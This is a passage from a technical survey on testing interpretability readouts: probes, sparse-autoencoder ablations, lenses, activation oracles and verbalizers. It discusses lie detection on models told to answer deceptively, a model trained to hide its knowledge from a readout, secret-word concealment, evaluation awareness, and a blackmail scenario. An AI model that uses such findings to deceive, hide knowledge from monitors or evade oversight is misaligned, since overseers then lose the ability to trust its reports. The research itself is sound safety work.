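| Stays | Stays | Neither depends on what the intervention altered | The intervention was too weak |

The first row is weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose h = (a, b), the probe reads only a, and the model uses only b. Intervening on both numbers then changes both outputs, even though the model doesn't use the number the probe reads. Narrower interventions make this less likely.

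The result in the second row is common. In *Lagged Coupling*, Xun (2026) fitted probes to six Pythia models at eight stages of training, then pushed the activations along each probe's direction. The probes had an AUC of at least 0.99 from the earliest stage, after 1,000 training steps. But in 43 of the 48 combinations of model and stage, the push affected the model's answer score no more than random pushes of the same size. In four of the other five, all early in training, the push made the model's answers worse.

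The models may not have used what the probes read. Alternatively, a direction that works well for reading a value may work poorly for changing it. In the earlier example with h = (z + n, n), pushing h along the best probe's direction also changes the second number, which the model needs for another purpose.

*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), which removes the directions that best predict whether a model will answer correctly, goes further and treats a low rate of changed answers as a sign that the information has no causal role. Before accepting that conclusion, an experimenter would need to check the margin, look for self-repair, and refit the probe, as Jiang recommends.

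The result also depends on which output is measured. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026), models reasoned in writing before they answered. Swapping a full internal state greatly changed which candidate answer the model mentioned next, but the final answer changed in only 0.5% of cases, compared with 0.3% without intervention. The swap's row in the table therefore depends on whether "the model's answer" means the next mention or the final one.

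### Splitting a truth probe into features

The study by Tiwari and colleagues, in which the probe and the model relied on only partly overlapping features, is a full example of the double measurement. It uses a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that learns to rebuild activations from a large dictionary of directions while using only a few of them at a time:

h ≈ f_1·d_1 + f_2·d_2 + …

Each d_i is a fixed direction, called a feature, and f_i is how active that feature is on the current input. Most f_i are zero on any one input. The probe's score splits the same way, with feature i contributing f_i × (w·d_i).

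The researchers gave Gemma-2-9B-Instruct 1,600 statements about subjects such as cities, inventors and chemical elements, and instructed it to answer deceptively. Their truth probe on layer 20 separated true statements from false ones with an AUC of 0.98. The researchers ranked the 16,384 features of that layer's autoencoder by alignment with the probe, |w·d_i|, and by the average gradient of the model's margin, which estimates how strongly the margin responds to a small change in f_i.

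As described earlier, removing features near the top of both rankings flipped up to 27% of the model's answers, while removing features that ranked high only for the probe flipped about 6% and removing random features flipped 1%. The probe's score shifted more without the probe-only features (a relative 0.24) than without the shared ones (0.05). The model still answered "True" or "False" every time, so the flips were not a sign of general breakdown.

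These results suggest that the probe mostly reads information the model doesn't use. A further comparison, with 16 features in every set, weakens that conclusion.

| Features removed | Answers flipped | Shift in the probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| Those that contribute most to the probe's score | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| Those high on both rankings | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Those best aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.16 |
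| Those the model's margin is most sensitive to | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.00 |

Alignment doesn't reflect how active a feature is. A feature with an alignment of 0.9 and an activity of 0.1 adds only 0.09 to the score, while one with an alignment of 0.3 and an activity of 4 adds 1.2. The researchers found the features in the first row by fitting a mask that accounts for both alignment and activity. Removing those features affected the probe and the model more than removing any other set did. It also flipped almost as many answers as removing the probe's entire direction, which flipped 18.1%.

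So this probe does read information that the model uses. The attempt to find that information from the probe's weights alone failed, and Tiwari and colleagues limit their conclusion to this failure. Removing the best-aligned features flipped half as many answers as removing the shared features, even though it took away more of the activation's length (13.9% compared with 5.7%), so the size of the disturbance doesn't explain the difference.

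Removing more features can have a smaller effect. Removing the top 96 shared features raised the flip rate to 31%, but removing all 126 brought it back down to 10%, because the lowest-ranked features pushed the margin in the opposite direction.

### What zeroing a feature leaves open

Tiwari and colleagues removed a feature by subtracting f_i·d_i from the activation, which sets the feature's contribution to zero. Zero is a typical value for a feature that is usually inactive, but if a feature is active on nearly every prompt, setting it to zero also removes a constant offset, as in the invented readout with k.

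The direction of the flips makes this a real possibility. In a run with 800 statements, removing 16 shared features changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 from "False" to "True". Factual accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. Some of the imbalance in flips arose because the model had originally answered "True" 710 times, but the rates also differed: 12.1% of the "True" answers flipped, compared with 4.4% of the "False" ones.

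Tiwari and colleagues explain the remaining difference by saying that the features carry evidence of truth, so the model leans towards "False" without them. A push towards "True" that is equally strong for every statement would produce much the same pattern.

Mean ablation would help separate these explanations. It subtracts (f_i − m_i)·d_i, where m_i is the feature's average activity, so it keeps the offset and removes only the variation between statements. If the answers no longer flipped, the model had probably been relying on the offset. Resampling would instead give each feature its activity on another statement. If the model's answers then changed mainly when the two statements differed in truth value, that would be good evidence that the model uses the information about truth in these features.

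Every test of this kind also depends on the autoencoder preserving what the probe reads. The researchers checked this on a second probe, which detects code written to pass visible tests by cheating. In Qwen3-8B, the rebuilt activations kept only 26% of that probe's margin. Removing 50 features flipped 32.7% of the probe's verdicts on the rebuilt activations but 2.1% on the real ones. The feature sets could not explain the probe's verdicts on the real activations, so the researchers drew no causal conclusions from them.

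### Causal faithfulness of lenses

For a lens, the double measurement compares the lens's token probabilities with the model's. A lens is *causally faithful* if interventions on the activation affect both in the same way. Belrose and colleagues divide causal faithfulness into two properties, and Li and Janson measure each on a scale from −1 to 1.

- *Magnitude correlation* asks whether the interventions that change the lens's prediction most also change the model's output most. For each intervention, the experimenter averages the size of each change over many inputs, then correlates the two averages across interventions.
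- *Direction similarity* asks whether the changes favour the same tokens. It is a cosine similarity between the two sets of changes in log-probability.

Suppose removing one direction lowers the lens's probability for "France" from 60% to 30%. If the model's output stays the same, the lens was relying on something the model doesn't use. If the model's probability for "France" rises sharply, the two effects may be similar in size but have opposite signs. A lens can fail in these ways because it is trained only to predict correctly, no matter how it does so. For instance, it might predict what later layers will bring in from other tokens.

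Belrose and colleagues searched for the directions with the most influence on the tuned lens, then set the model's activation along each one to its mean. At layer 18 of Pythia-410M, the rank correlation between a direction's influence on the lens and its influence on the model was 0.89. No direction had a large influence on the lens and little on the model. To test whether changing a direction affected the lens and the model in similar ways, they resampled the lens's ten most influential directions in Pythia-160M. The effects were more similar at later layers, and somewhat more similar for the tuned lens than for the logit lens.

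Li and Janson built an alternative, the *optimal constant attention lens*. It runs the model's remaining layers on the last token's activation, but replaces the output of each later attention layer at that token with a fitted constant, as in optimal ablation. This blocks new information from other tokens, while the later MLPs still process what is already there. On GPT-2-XL, this lens scored higher than the tuned lens on both properties at every layer. The advantage held for five kinds of intervention, including resampling.

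Some of that advantage is built in, since the lens and the model pass the altered activation through the same MLPs. This is a strength for predicting what the model will do, but less clearly one for finding an answer that the model won't give. Li and Janson also tested both lenses on topic classification with wrong examples in the prompt, which tend to push the final output toward wrong answers. Both lenses were most useful here where they differed from the model's output. At its best layer, Li and Janson's lens was 28.8 percentage points more accurate than that output, compared with 19.2 points for the tuned lens.

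### Knowledge that the model doesn't express

*MechELK* (2026) defines latent knowledge as a correct answer that a linear function can read from some layer even though the model gives a different answer. If researchers use a probe to claim that the model knows an answer but isn't using it, then changing what the probe reads should not change the output. An unchanged output is evidence against the probe only if the output should have changed under the claim being tested, and whether it should have depends on why the model answers wrongly.

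The knowledge may reach the model's output scores but be lost when a threshold turns those scores into an answer. Villuri and colleagues found this in their smallest model, which answered "YES" to every question. Its margin (the score for "YES" minus the score for "NO") averaged 4.6 standard deviations above the point where the answer would change.

With an offset that large, counting flipped answers is nearly useless. If the margins followed a normal curve, lowering them all by two standard deviations would flip about 0.5% of the answers, compared with about 48% if the margins were centred on the threshold. A better prediction is that removing what the probe reads should make the margins worse at ranking valid conclusions above invalid ones, even if the model still answers "YES".

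Villuri and colleagues didn't run that test, and they describe their probes as correlational. They did show that changing the prompt could elicit the knowledge. Adding four worked examples moved the average margin to within 0.01 standard deviations of the threshold and raised accuracy from 50% to 82%, while the order of the margins stayed broadly the same (rank correlation 0.79).

They reserve the term *concealment* for cases where a probe succeeds but the margin has an AUC near 0.5. Little of the gap in their logic task was concealment. The probe's AUC exceeded the margin's by 0.076 in the smallest model and by only 0.008 in the largest, which had 8 billion parameters. When both AUCs are low, the knowledge is probably absent, or at least no linear probe can find it. For example, when the smallest model had to follow four to six moves through a maze, the probe had an AUC of 0.58 and the margin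 0.54.

A model might also know the right answer and deliberately choose a wrong one. It still uses its knowledge, because it has to identify the right answer to avoid it. If an experimenter changed the model's internal state so that a different option looked correct to it, the model should start avoiding that option. If the output stayed the same, that would be evidence against the readout. By contrast, a model that gives the same refusal to every question may not use the answer at all.

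### What can stand in for a change in the output

When the output is not expected to change, the experimenter needs another prediction that could fail. One is that the right answer will appear once whatever is blocking it is removed. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (Davide and Collovà, 2026) tested this on Minerva-7B, an Italian and English model. The prompts contained falsehoods, for instance asking how many inhabitants London, the capital of France, has. In 25 cases the model accepted the falsehood even though a Jacobian lens ranked the correct name among its top ten tokens.

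Davide and Collovà then removed the direction for the false name from layers 19 to 29. This corrected the answer in 11 of the 25 cases and made it worse in 3. Removing a random direction, the direction for an unrelated word or the direction for the correct name corrected none. To check that the method removes what it is supposed to, they also removed the correct name's direction on 116 prompts where the model had given that name, and the name disappeared from 99 of the answers.

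The controls make it unlikely that an arbitrary disturbance of this size would have worked. But there are only 25 cases, and 18 of them use the same type of wording. The corrected answers also may not have come from the representations that the lens read. Once the model could no longer write "London", it may have recalled "Paris" afresh. To test this, an experimenter could replace the representation of Paris with that of Rome and see whether the corrected answer becomes "Rome".

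Davide and Collovà also removed the direction of a linear probe, but this corrected none of the 25 answers. They take this as proof that a probe can decode information that doesn't control the output. The test can't support that conclusion, because the probe classified whether the question's premise was true. There is no reason to expect that deleting this information would make the model produce the correct name, and it might even make the model more likely to accept a falsehood. An informative test would remove the direction on prompts where the model normally rejects the false premise. The probe was also only about 61% accurate in the layers where they removed its direction, compared with 77% at layer 10.

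A second kind of evidence comes from adding information instead of removing it. Dingeto (2026), in *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, built a readout for multiple-choice questions. It uses the average difference between the activation at the correct option and the activations at the wrong ones as a direction, and picks the option in a new question that scores highest along it. When eight models were told to answer wrongly, the readout picked the correct option 70% to 87% of the time, compared with 28% to 40% on questions the models couldn't answer.

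Dingeto then added the direction to the activations at a wrong option in Gemma-2-9B. The model chose that option 18.9% of the time, compared with 0.5% when a random direction was added. Adding the direction that promotes the option's letter in the output had no effect, so the readout's direction isn't simply a planned answer. The experiment shows that the model can use the readout's direction but not that it depends on it, and Dingeto reports that an ablation also failed to establish dependence.

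Readouts of concealed answers need one more control, which is to fit the probe on honest answers and test it on concealed ones. Without it, when there are only two options, a probe can find the truth by reading the lie the model is about to tell and reversing it. One of Dingeto's probes scored 0.985 this way but fell to chance under the control, while the main readout passed.

A readout of knowledge should also fail when the knowledge is gone. Dingeto applied *unlearning*, further training meant to remove chosen knowledge, to Gemma-2-9B. The readout's accuracy fell from 0.85 to 0.39, close to the 0.35 it reached on questions the model had never been able to answer. Its accuracy stayed at 0.90 or above in two models that other researchers had modified to withhold answers without removing the knowledge.

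This contrast is useful but not conclusive. The unlearning method works by disrupting the model's representations, so the readout could fail while some of the facts survive in the weights. Light retraining is known to recover part of what such methods remove. The damage also spread to a subject that wasn't targeted. When Dingeto targeted only cybersecurity, accuracy fell to 0.34 on that subject and from 0.91 to 0.68 on biology.

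Pathway tests can also be used, because they measure the readout's answer instead of the model's. Even if a model labels "Paris is in France" as false, an experimenter can replace its internal facts about Paris with those about Tokyo and check that the probe's verdict changes accordingly. The same swap can test whether the model uses these facts to answer another question. A model that lies about the country might still rely on it when asked which currency to take to Paris, in which case the swap should change its answer.

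Even with these tests, a readout's failure to detect knowledge doesn't prove that the model lacks it. Dingeto trained one model to answer wrongly unless a trigger was present, and also to hide its knowledge from the readout. Without the trigger, the readout's accuracy was 0.34, about the same as for unknown questions, and a nonlinear probe did no better. But the model was right only 11% of the time on questions where guessing would give 25%, so it must have been using the correct answers to avoid them.

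## Testing readouts that can work out the answer themselves

Dingeto's last model had knowledge that the readout missed. A reporter built from a language model can also make the opposite mistake, giving a correct answer that the subject model never reached. Testing a reporter therefore requires checking where its answer came from as well as whether it is right.

### How activations get into a reporter

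*Activation oracles* are the question-answering reporters described earlier. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, built each oracle from a copy of the subject model. They ran the subject model on a text and stored its residual stream at one layer. The oracle's prompt contained the number of that layer, a row of placeholder tokens and a question such as "Is this statement true?" After the oracle's second layer, they changed its own activation h at each placeholder to

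h′ = h + |h| · v/|v|,

where v is the stored activation and |v| is its length. The rest of the oracle then ran as usual.

The training set had about a million examples. Some were questions about the instructions a chatbot had received, and others were yes-or-no questions with known answers, such as whether a film review was positive. In the largest group, 600,000 examples, the oracle had to predict the words just before or after the stretch of text that the activations came from. That task needs no labels, but it also trains the oracle to recover text.

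The natural language autoencoders of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replace the placeholder's embedding with the activation, rescaled to a fixed length. Training begins with descriptions that Claude wrote from the source text, without seeing the activations. This stage therefore teaches the *verbalizer*, the module that writes descriptions, to repeat what another model inferred from the text. Reinforcement learning for accurate reconstruction follows.

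Accurately reconstructing an activation from a description doesn't show that the description is true. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites a similar system whose descriptions identified the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, although linear probes were better at classifying the same activations. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) found that, in a synthetic setting with known answers, the two modules developed private codes in which reconstruction relied on false statements. The reconstruction score therefore can't replace a test of where an answer comes from.

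### Three sources of a right answer

Suppose the subject model reads "My name is Mohammad Aziz" and an experimenter asks the reporter which country this person comes from. The reporter answers "Pakistan", as the subject model would. This could happen in three ways.

- **The subject's conclusion.** The subject model linked the name to Pakistan, and the reporter read that link from the activations.
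- **Recovered text.** The reporter recovered the name from the activations and worked out the country for itself.
- **Prior knowledge.** The reporter ignored the activations and gave a likely answer to the question.

A reporter's answer is evidence about what the subject model knows only if the reporter got it from the subject's own conclusion. When the reporter is a copy of the subject model, accuracy is a poor guide to where the answer came from, because both models tend to draw the same inference from the same text.

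The reporter could realistically be recovering the text. Li and colleagues trained a Llama model to reconstruct a text from all its activations at layer 15. The reconstructions scored 95 out of 100 on BLEU, a measure of word overlap. The researchers then gave the reconstructed text, without any activations, to an ordinary Llama model and asked it the factual questions described earlier. Its average accuracy was 0.64, the same as the trained reporter's. Reconstructions from a single activation were much worse, with a BLEU of 13 at best. They often kept the form of a sentence but changed details, such as a film's release date. Recovering the text would therefore be enough to explain the reporter's accuracy, but these results don't show that the reporter worked this way.

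*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) splits the readout into two stages, which makes the steps easier to inspect. The first stage turns the activation into text without access to the question, and the second answers the question from that text. An auditor can check whether the text mentions Pakistan or only the name, though the first stage might have added the country rather than read it from the activation.

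Removing the activations is a natural control, but it removes both the subject's conclusion and the recovered text. If the reporter still gives the right answer, its prior knowledge was enough. If it doesn't, the original answer could have come from either the subject's conclusion or the recovered text. The table shows what should happen to an answer from each source.

| Change | Subject's conclusion | Recovered text | Prior knowledge |
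|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the activations | Answer is lost | Answer is lost | Answer stays |
| Use activations from another prompt | Answer follows the other prompt | Answer follows the other prompt | Answer stays |
| Give the reporter the text instead of the activations | Answer is lost, unless the reporter would reach the same conclusion | Answer stays | Answer stays |
| Change the subject's belief and keep the text | Answer changes | Answer stays | Answer stays |

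Only the last change separates the subject's conclusion from recovered text in every case.

Bauer and colleagues tried to make recovered text less useful. They split a model's written reasoning in two, gave the oracle activations from the first part, and asked it about the second. A separate language model chose questions that would be hard to answer from the first part's text alone. This helps, but an oracle that is a copy of the subject model could still recover the first part and continue the reasoning much as the subject would, so a comparison with the text-only model is still necessary. On one task, explaining why Qwen3-8B was about to backtrack, the original oracle scored 2.10 out of 5 with activations from the last 50 tokens, higher than Qwen3-8B itself scored with the full text. With only the final activation, the oracle scored 1.26.

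Prior knowledge includes whatever the question suggests. Li and colleagues found that the reporter was less accurate when the question contained a wrong suggestion, such as a sport that the athlete "must" play. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) controls for a simpler bias, a possible preference for the option that comes last. The researchers asked an oracle whether a model believed it was in evaluation or deployment, then repeated the question with the options reversed. Averaging the score differences should largely cancel the bias.

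### What counts as a blank activation

The injection formula changes what zero and mean ablation do. If v is zero, v/|v| is 0/0, which is undefined. Software often avoids this by adding a tiny constant to the denominator, which gives h′ = h. The oracle then receives a bare placeholder, an input that never occurred in its training. In an autoencoder, the activation replaces the placeholder's embedding, so a literal zero would erase the placeholder as well. "Zero ablation" can therefore mean different things for two reporters, and the experimenter has to state which vector entered the network.

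The mean has a defined direction but is too short. Suppose the only two activations are (1, 7) and (1, −7), each about 7.1 long. Their mean is (1, 0), which has length 1. The formula gives every injected vector the same length, so it scales the mean up about seven times as much as the real activations. The first number is the same for both inputs and is normally 14% of the vector's length, but in the rescaled mean it is all of it. An answer to this input may therefore reflect an unusually strong signal instead of the absence of one.

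The solution is to average after rescaling:

h′ = h + |h| · E[v/|v|]

In the example, the rescaled vectors are roughly (0.14, 0.99) and (0.14, −0.99), and their average is (0.14, 0). The shared part now has its usual strength.

Partial ablations have the same problem. Suppose the activation (3, 4) is rescaled to (0.6, 0.8) before it enters the oracle. If an experimenter sets the second number to zero before rescaling, the first rises from 0.6 to 1, so a change in the answer could come from removing the second number or from increasing the first. Setting the second number to zero after rescaling leaves the first at 0.6. Halving the whole activation before rescaling has no effect, because rescaling undoes it.

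The size of the injected vector affects real reporters. When Bauer and colleagues doubled the injection strength, their oracle's score on a test for invented details improved from 79% to 85%. Karvonen and colleagues also gave oracles the difference between a fine-tuned model's activation and the original model's. If the two models are almost identical, the formula enlarges a tiny difference to full strength. The difference between two models that have learned the same facts would be a useful control.

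A random vector of the same length tests whether any vector of the right size would produce the answer. But it lacks the structure of real activations, so the reporter may fall back on prior knowledge or behave erratically. Activations from another prompt are more realistic. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) swaps activations this way while keeping the list of candidate concepts fixed, to test whether the ranking depends on the activation. The substitute prompt should have the same number of tokens as the original, since the number of placeholders reveals the length of the text.

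The substituted activation should also come from a different prompt. *A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting* (2026), which tested passing activations between models, used both same-length random vectors and activations from the wrong example. The experiment matched examples by prompt length, but 13 of the 396 had no partner and received their own activations, so the researchers repeated the test on the other 383.

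For most readout tests, activations from another prompt are the best control for prior knowledge, and the correctly scaled mean activation can serve as a check. Neither can show whether the reporter read the subject's conclusion or read only its prompt and worked out the answer itself.

### PersonaQA: a subject with different facts

Li and colleagues separated these sources by teaching the subject model facts that the reporter didn't know. Their dataset, PersonaQA, describes 72 invented people, each with a country and a favourite food, drink, music genre, sport and board game. They fine-tuned subject models on 250 biographies and 250 interviews for each person. The facts came in three versions.

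- In the original version, the facts fit the name. Mohammad Aziz comes from Pakistan and likes cricket.
- In the shuffled version, the same facts belong to different people. Mohammad Aziz comes from France and likes skiing.
- In the fantasy version, the names and facts are made up. Gravos Brixuna comes from Veloria and plays zephyrball.

The subject model read only "My name is" followed by a name. The reporter, a Llama model trained to answer questions about activations but not trained on PersonaQA, then had to supply each fact. The table shows the reporter's accuracy. The last two columns use the same subject model and differ only in which facts count as correct.

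| Fact | Original subject, original facts | Shuffled subject, shuffled facts | Shuffled subject, original facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 72% | 3% | 94% |
| Food | 19% | 3% | 17% |
| Drink | 1% | 0% | 3% |
| Music genre | 33% | 6% | 49% |
| Sport | 29% | 8% | 36% |
| Board game | 42% | 1% | 42% |

When the subject model had learned a different country, the reporter still gave the original one 94% of the time. Someone who tested only the original subject model would have seen 72% accuracy and might have concluded that the reporter was reading the model's knowledge. On the fantasy facts, the reporter scored 0% throughout, although the subject model trained on them could complete sentences such as "Gravos Brixuna is from" with the right country 86% of the time.

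Li and colleagues conclude that the reporter was relying on its own knowledge. That is the most natural explanation of the 94%, but the reporter may instead have been reading old associations between names and countries from the subject model's activations. The subject was also a Llama model and had presumably learned those associations long before the researchers taught it the shuffled facts, so its activations may still have carried them.

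The subject model may also not have retrieved the new fact. The prompt "My name is Mohammad Aziz" gives it little need to retrieve the person's country, and a readout of activations cannot access a fact that stays in the weights. In a larger fantasy dataset, linear probes on layer 15 averaged only 25% accuracy across the six facts. Guessing would score at least 10%, because each fact had at most ten possible values. A prompt such as "Mohammad Aziz comes from" would be a fairer test, because the model has to retrieve the country to complete the sentence.

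Stronger evidence comes from a further experiment, in which Li and colleagues trained a reporter on the fantasy facts and gave it activations from a subject model that had not been trained on them. The reporter's accuracy still averaged 27%, and was 45% on favourite foods. Guessing among ten options could explain some of this, and all of the 12% on countries. But 45% is well above the 10% expected from guessing, and the facts could not have come from the subject model, so the reporter probably recognized the names and answered from its own training.

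When Li and colleagues trained Ministral to read Llama's activations, it scored between 0% and 20% on the factual questions. These scores count against using a reporter from a different model family, which might seem safer because its knowledge would differ more from the subject's.

### Changing the belief while keeping the text

The shuffled facts are informative because both subject models get the same prompt, naming Mohammad Aziz, though one has learned that he comes from Pakistan and the other that he comes from France. A reporter that recovers the name and infers the country will give the same answer for both models, whereas one that reads the subject's conclusion will give different answers. Li and colleagues propose generalizing this test with questions that the subject and the reporter answer differently when given the same text. If the subject's activations change the reporter's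 answer, this suggests that the reporter is reading the subject's knowledge.

Some evidence suggests that newer reporters can do this. Karvonen and colleagues rebuilt the shuffled version with 100 people and used oracles trained only on the original subject models. For three open models, accuracy rose from about 5% with an untrained reporter to about 14%, and an oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%. The shuffled facts can't be inferred from the names, so the improvement is unlikely to come from recovered text or prior knowledge. The low scores are harder to interpret because the open subject models' activations may not represent the facts very clearly. These models answered over 80% of open-ended questions about the people correctly, but only about 55% of yes-or-no questions.

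Models with a secret word offer a cleaner case because the word never appears in the prompt. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, ran the same prompt through an original model and a version trained to conceal a word, then gave the difference between the activations to a verbalizer. Across 20 secret words for each of four models, the descriptions named most of the words correctly. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, included a condition in which models with different secret words produced controlled, uninformative text. An oracle trained only on the original model still recovered many of the words from models that had learned to give hints. Both results show that a reporter can find something that isn't in the text. But a secret word that shapes a model's training throughout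 may be much easier to find than a belief about one statement.

Changing the text is a weaker test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined whether their verbalizer could detect that Claude Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested. The verbalizer's descriptions mentioned testing more often on safety evaluations than on ordinary conversations, and rewriting the evaluations to look more realistic tended to make these mentions less frequent. A verbalizer that recovered the gist of the prompt and inferred from it whether the prompt looked like a test would show the same pattern. The researchers argue that a verbalizer with a single activation is less able to make such inferences than a model with the full text, but acknowledge that it might infer more than the activation contains.

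They also kept the prompts fixed and added a direction for "being tested" to Claude's activations. In all six evaluations, mentions of testing rose when they added the direction and fell when they subtracted it. This is better evidence, but Claude wrote a new response each time, so some of the text changed. The researchers also added the direction at every layer, including the one the verbalizer reads, so the verbalizer may simply have described the added vector.

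A stricter version would use one recorded response and add the direction only at an earlier layer. Because the residual stream carries an added vector forward, the experimenter would subtract it before passing the activation to the reporter. The activation would then differ from the original only by the later layers' reaction to the vector.

Some interventions on activations also change the text that can be recovered from them. If an experimenter replaces the representation of "Paris" with that of "Tokyo", the reporter may recover the word "Tokyo" and work out the country from that. A text reconstructor like the one Li and colleagues trained would reveal the changed word. The test avoids this problem only if the reconstructor still returns the original sentence.

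### The scrubbing hypothesis and the swap that should flip the answer

A small invented version of PersonaQA shows how to turn this into a causal scrubbing test. One copy of the subject model, O, has learned that Mohammad Aziz comes from Pakistan and Claire Martin from France. Another copy, S, has learned these facts with the countries swapped. Running each copy on each name gives four sets of activations.

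The hypothesis is that the reporter's answer depends only on b, the country that the subject model assigns to the person. In the interpretation graph, the name and the choice of copy determine b, and b alone determines the answer. Scrubbing may therefore swap any two sets of activations with the same b. For example, Aziz in O and Martin in S both have b = Pakistan, so swapping their activations should leave the answer unchanged.

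The matching interchange intervention keeps the name and changes b by replacing the activations for Aziz in O with those for Aziz in S. If the hypothesis is true, the answer should change from "Pakistan" to "France".

Three simple reporters would give these results:

| Reporter | Accuracy against the subject's belief | Agreement after scrubbing | Answers that flip when only the belief changes |
|---|---|---|---|
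| Reads b | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Recovers the name and infers the country | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Always answers "France" | 50% | 100% | 0% |

The reporter that recovers the name fails the scrubbing test because half of the permitted swaps replace one name with the other. The other half leave the activations unchanged. The reporter that always answers "France" passes, as did the earlier one that always answered "No", and only the interchange intervention shows that it isn't reading b.

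These swaps replace everything the reporter receives from the subject, so the experimenter only needs to run the reporter once for each set of activations and then compare the four answers.

A real reporter may mix all three sources. Comparing its scores can then show more than comparing its answers. Suppose the reporter's score for "France" minus its score for "Pakistan" is as follows:

| | Aziz | Martin |
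|---|---|---|
| Copy O | −2 (believes Pakistan) | 3 (believes France) |
| Copy S | −1 (believes France) | 2 (believes Pakistan) |

The reporter answers "Pakistan" for Aziz and "France" for Martin whichever copy it reads, so no answer flips. But the subject's belief does affect the reporter's score, which averages 1 when the subject believes France and 0 when it believes Pakistan. The name has four times as much influence, shifting the average from −1.5 for Aziz to 2.5 for Martin. The overall average of 0.5 is a slight bias towards "France" that depends on neither the belief nor the name.

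Before drawing conclusions from a test like this, the experimenter should ask both copies where each person comes from, to confirm that they learned the intended facts, and use a probe to check that the activations carry the answer. Fine-tuning also changes a model in ways unrelated to the facts. A third copy that learned the same facts as O, from differently worded biographies, would show how much these other changes matter. Replacing O's activations with the third copy's should not change the reporter's answers.

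### When a reporter doesn't mention something

The tests so far start from an answer the reporter gave. When the reporter doesn't name a concept, the result is harder to interpret, because the concept may still be in the activations. Bersia and Gaintseva found cases where a linear probe could recover a concept from inside the oracle even though the oracle's answer left it out.

In one evaluation from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' study of test awareness, Claude had an opportunity to blackmail an engineer and sometimes wrote that the scenario looked like a test. The verbalizer's descriptions didn't mention this suspicion, even for tokens right next to such a remark. What a verbalizer describes can also depend on the layer it reads. For a model with a hidden motive to please the system that scored its answers, a verbalizer that read a layer just before the midpoint described the motive, but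 verbalizers for a layer two-thirds of the way through did not.

Filtering out unreliable answers makes omissions more common. Bauer and colleagues asked an oracle for a model's secret word ten times and accepted an answer only if at least eight attempts agreed. This raised accuracy from 46.6% to 94.3%, but only 19.4% of cases passed the filter. All of these models had a secret word, so treating the other 80.6% of cases as evidence of no secret would always have been wrong.

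When a reporter doesn't mention a concept, the experimenter needs a positive control for that concept to interpret the omission. The reporter should be able to name the concept when given activations that are known to contain it and that come from the same layer of the same subject model. If it can't, its failure to mention the concept elsewhere is uninformative. Even if it can, the concept may take a different form on another prompt, so a separate probe trained on that concept is a useful second check.
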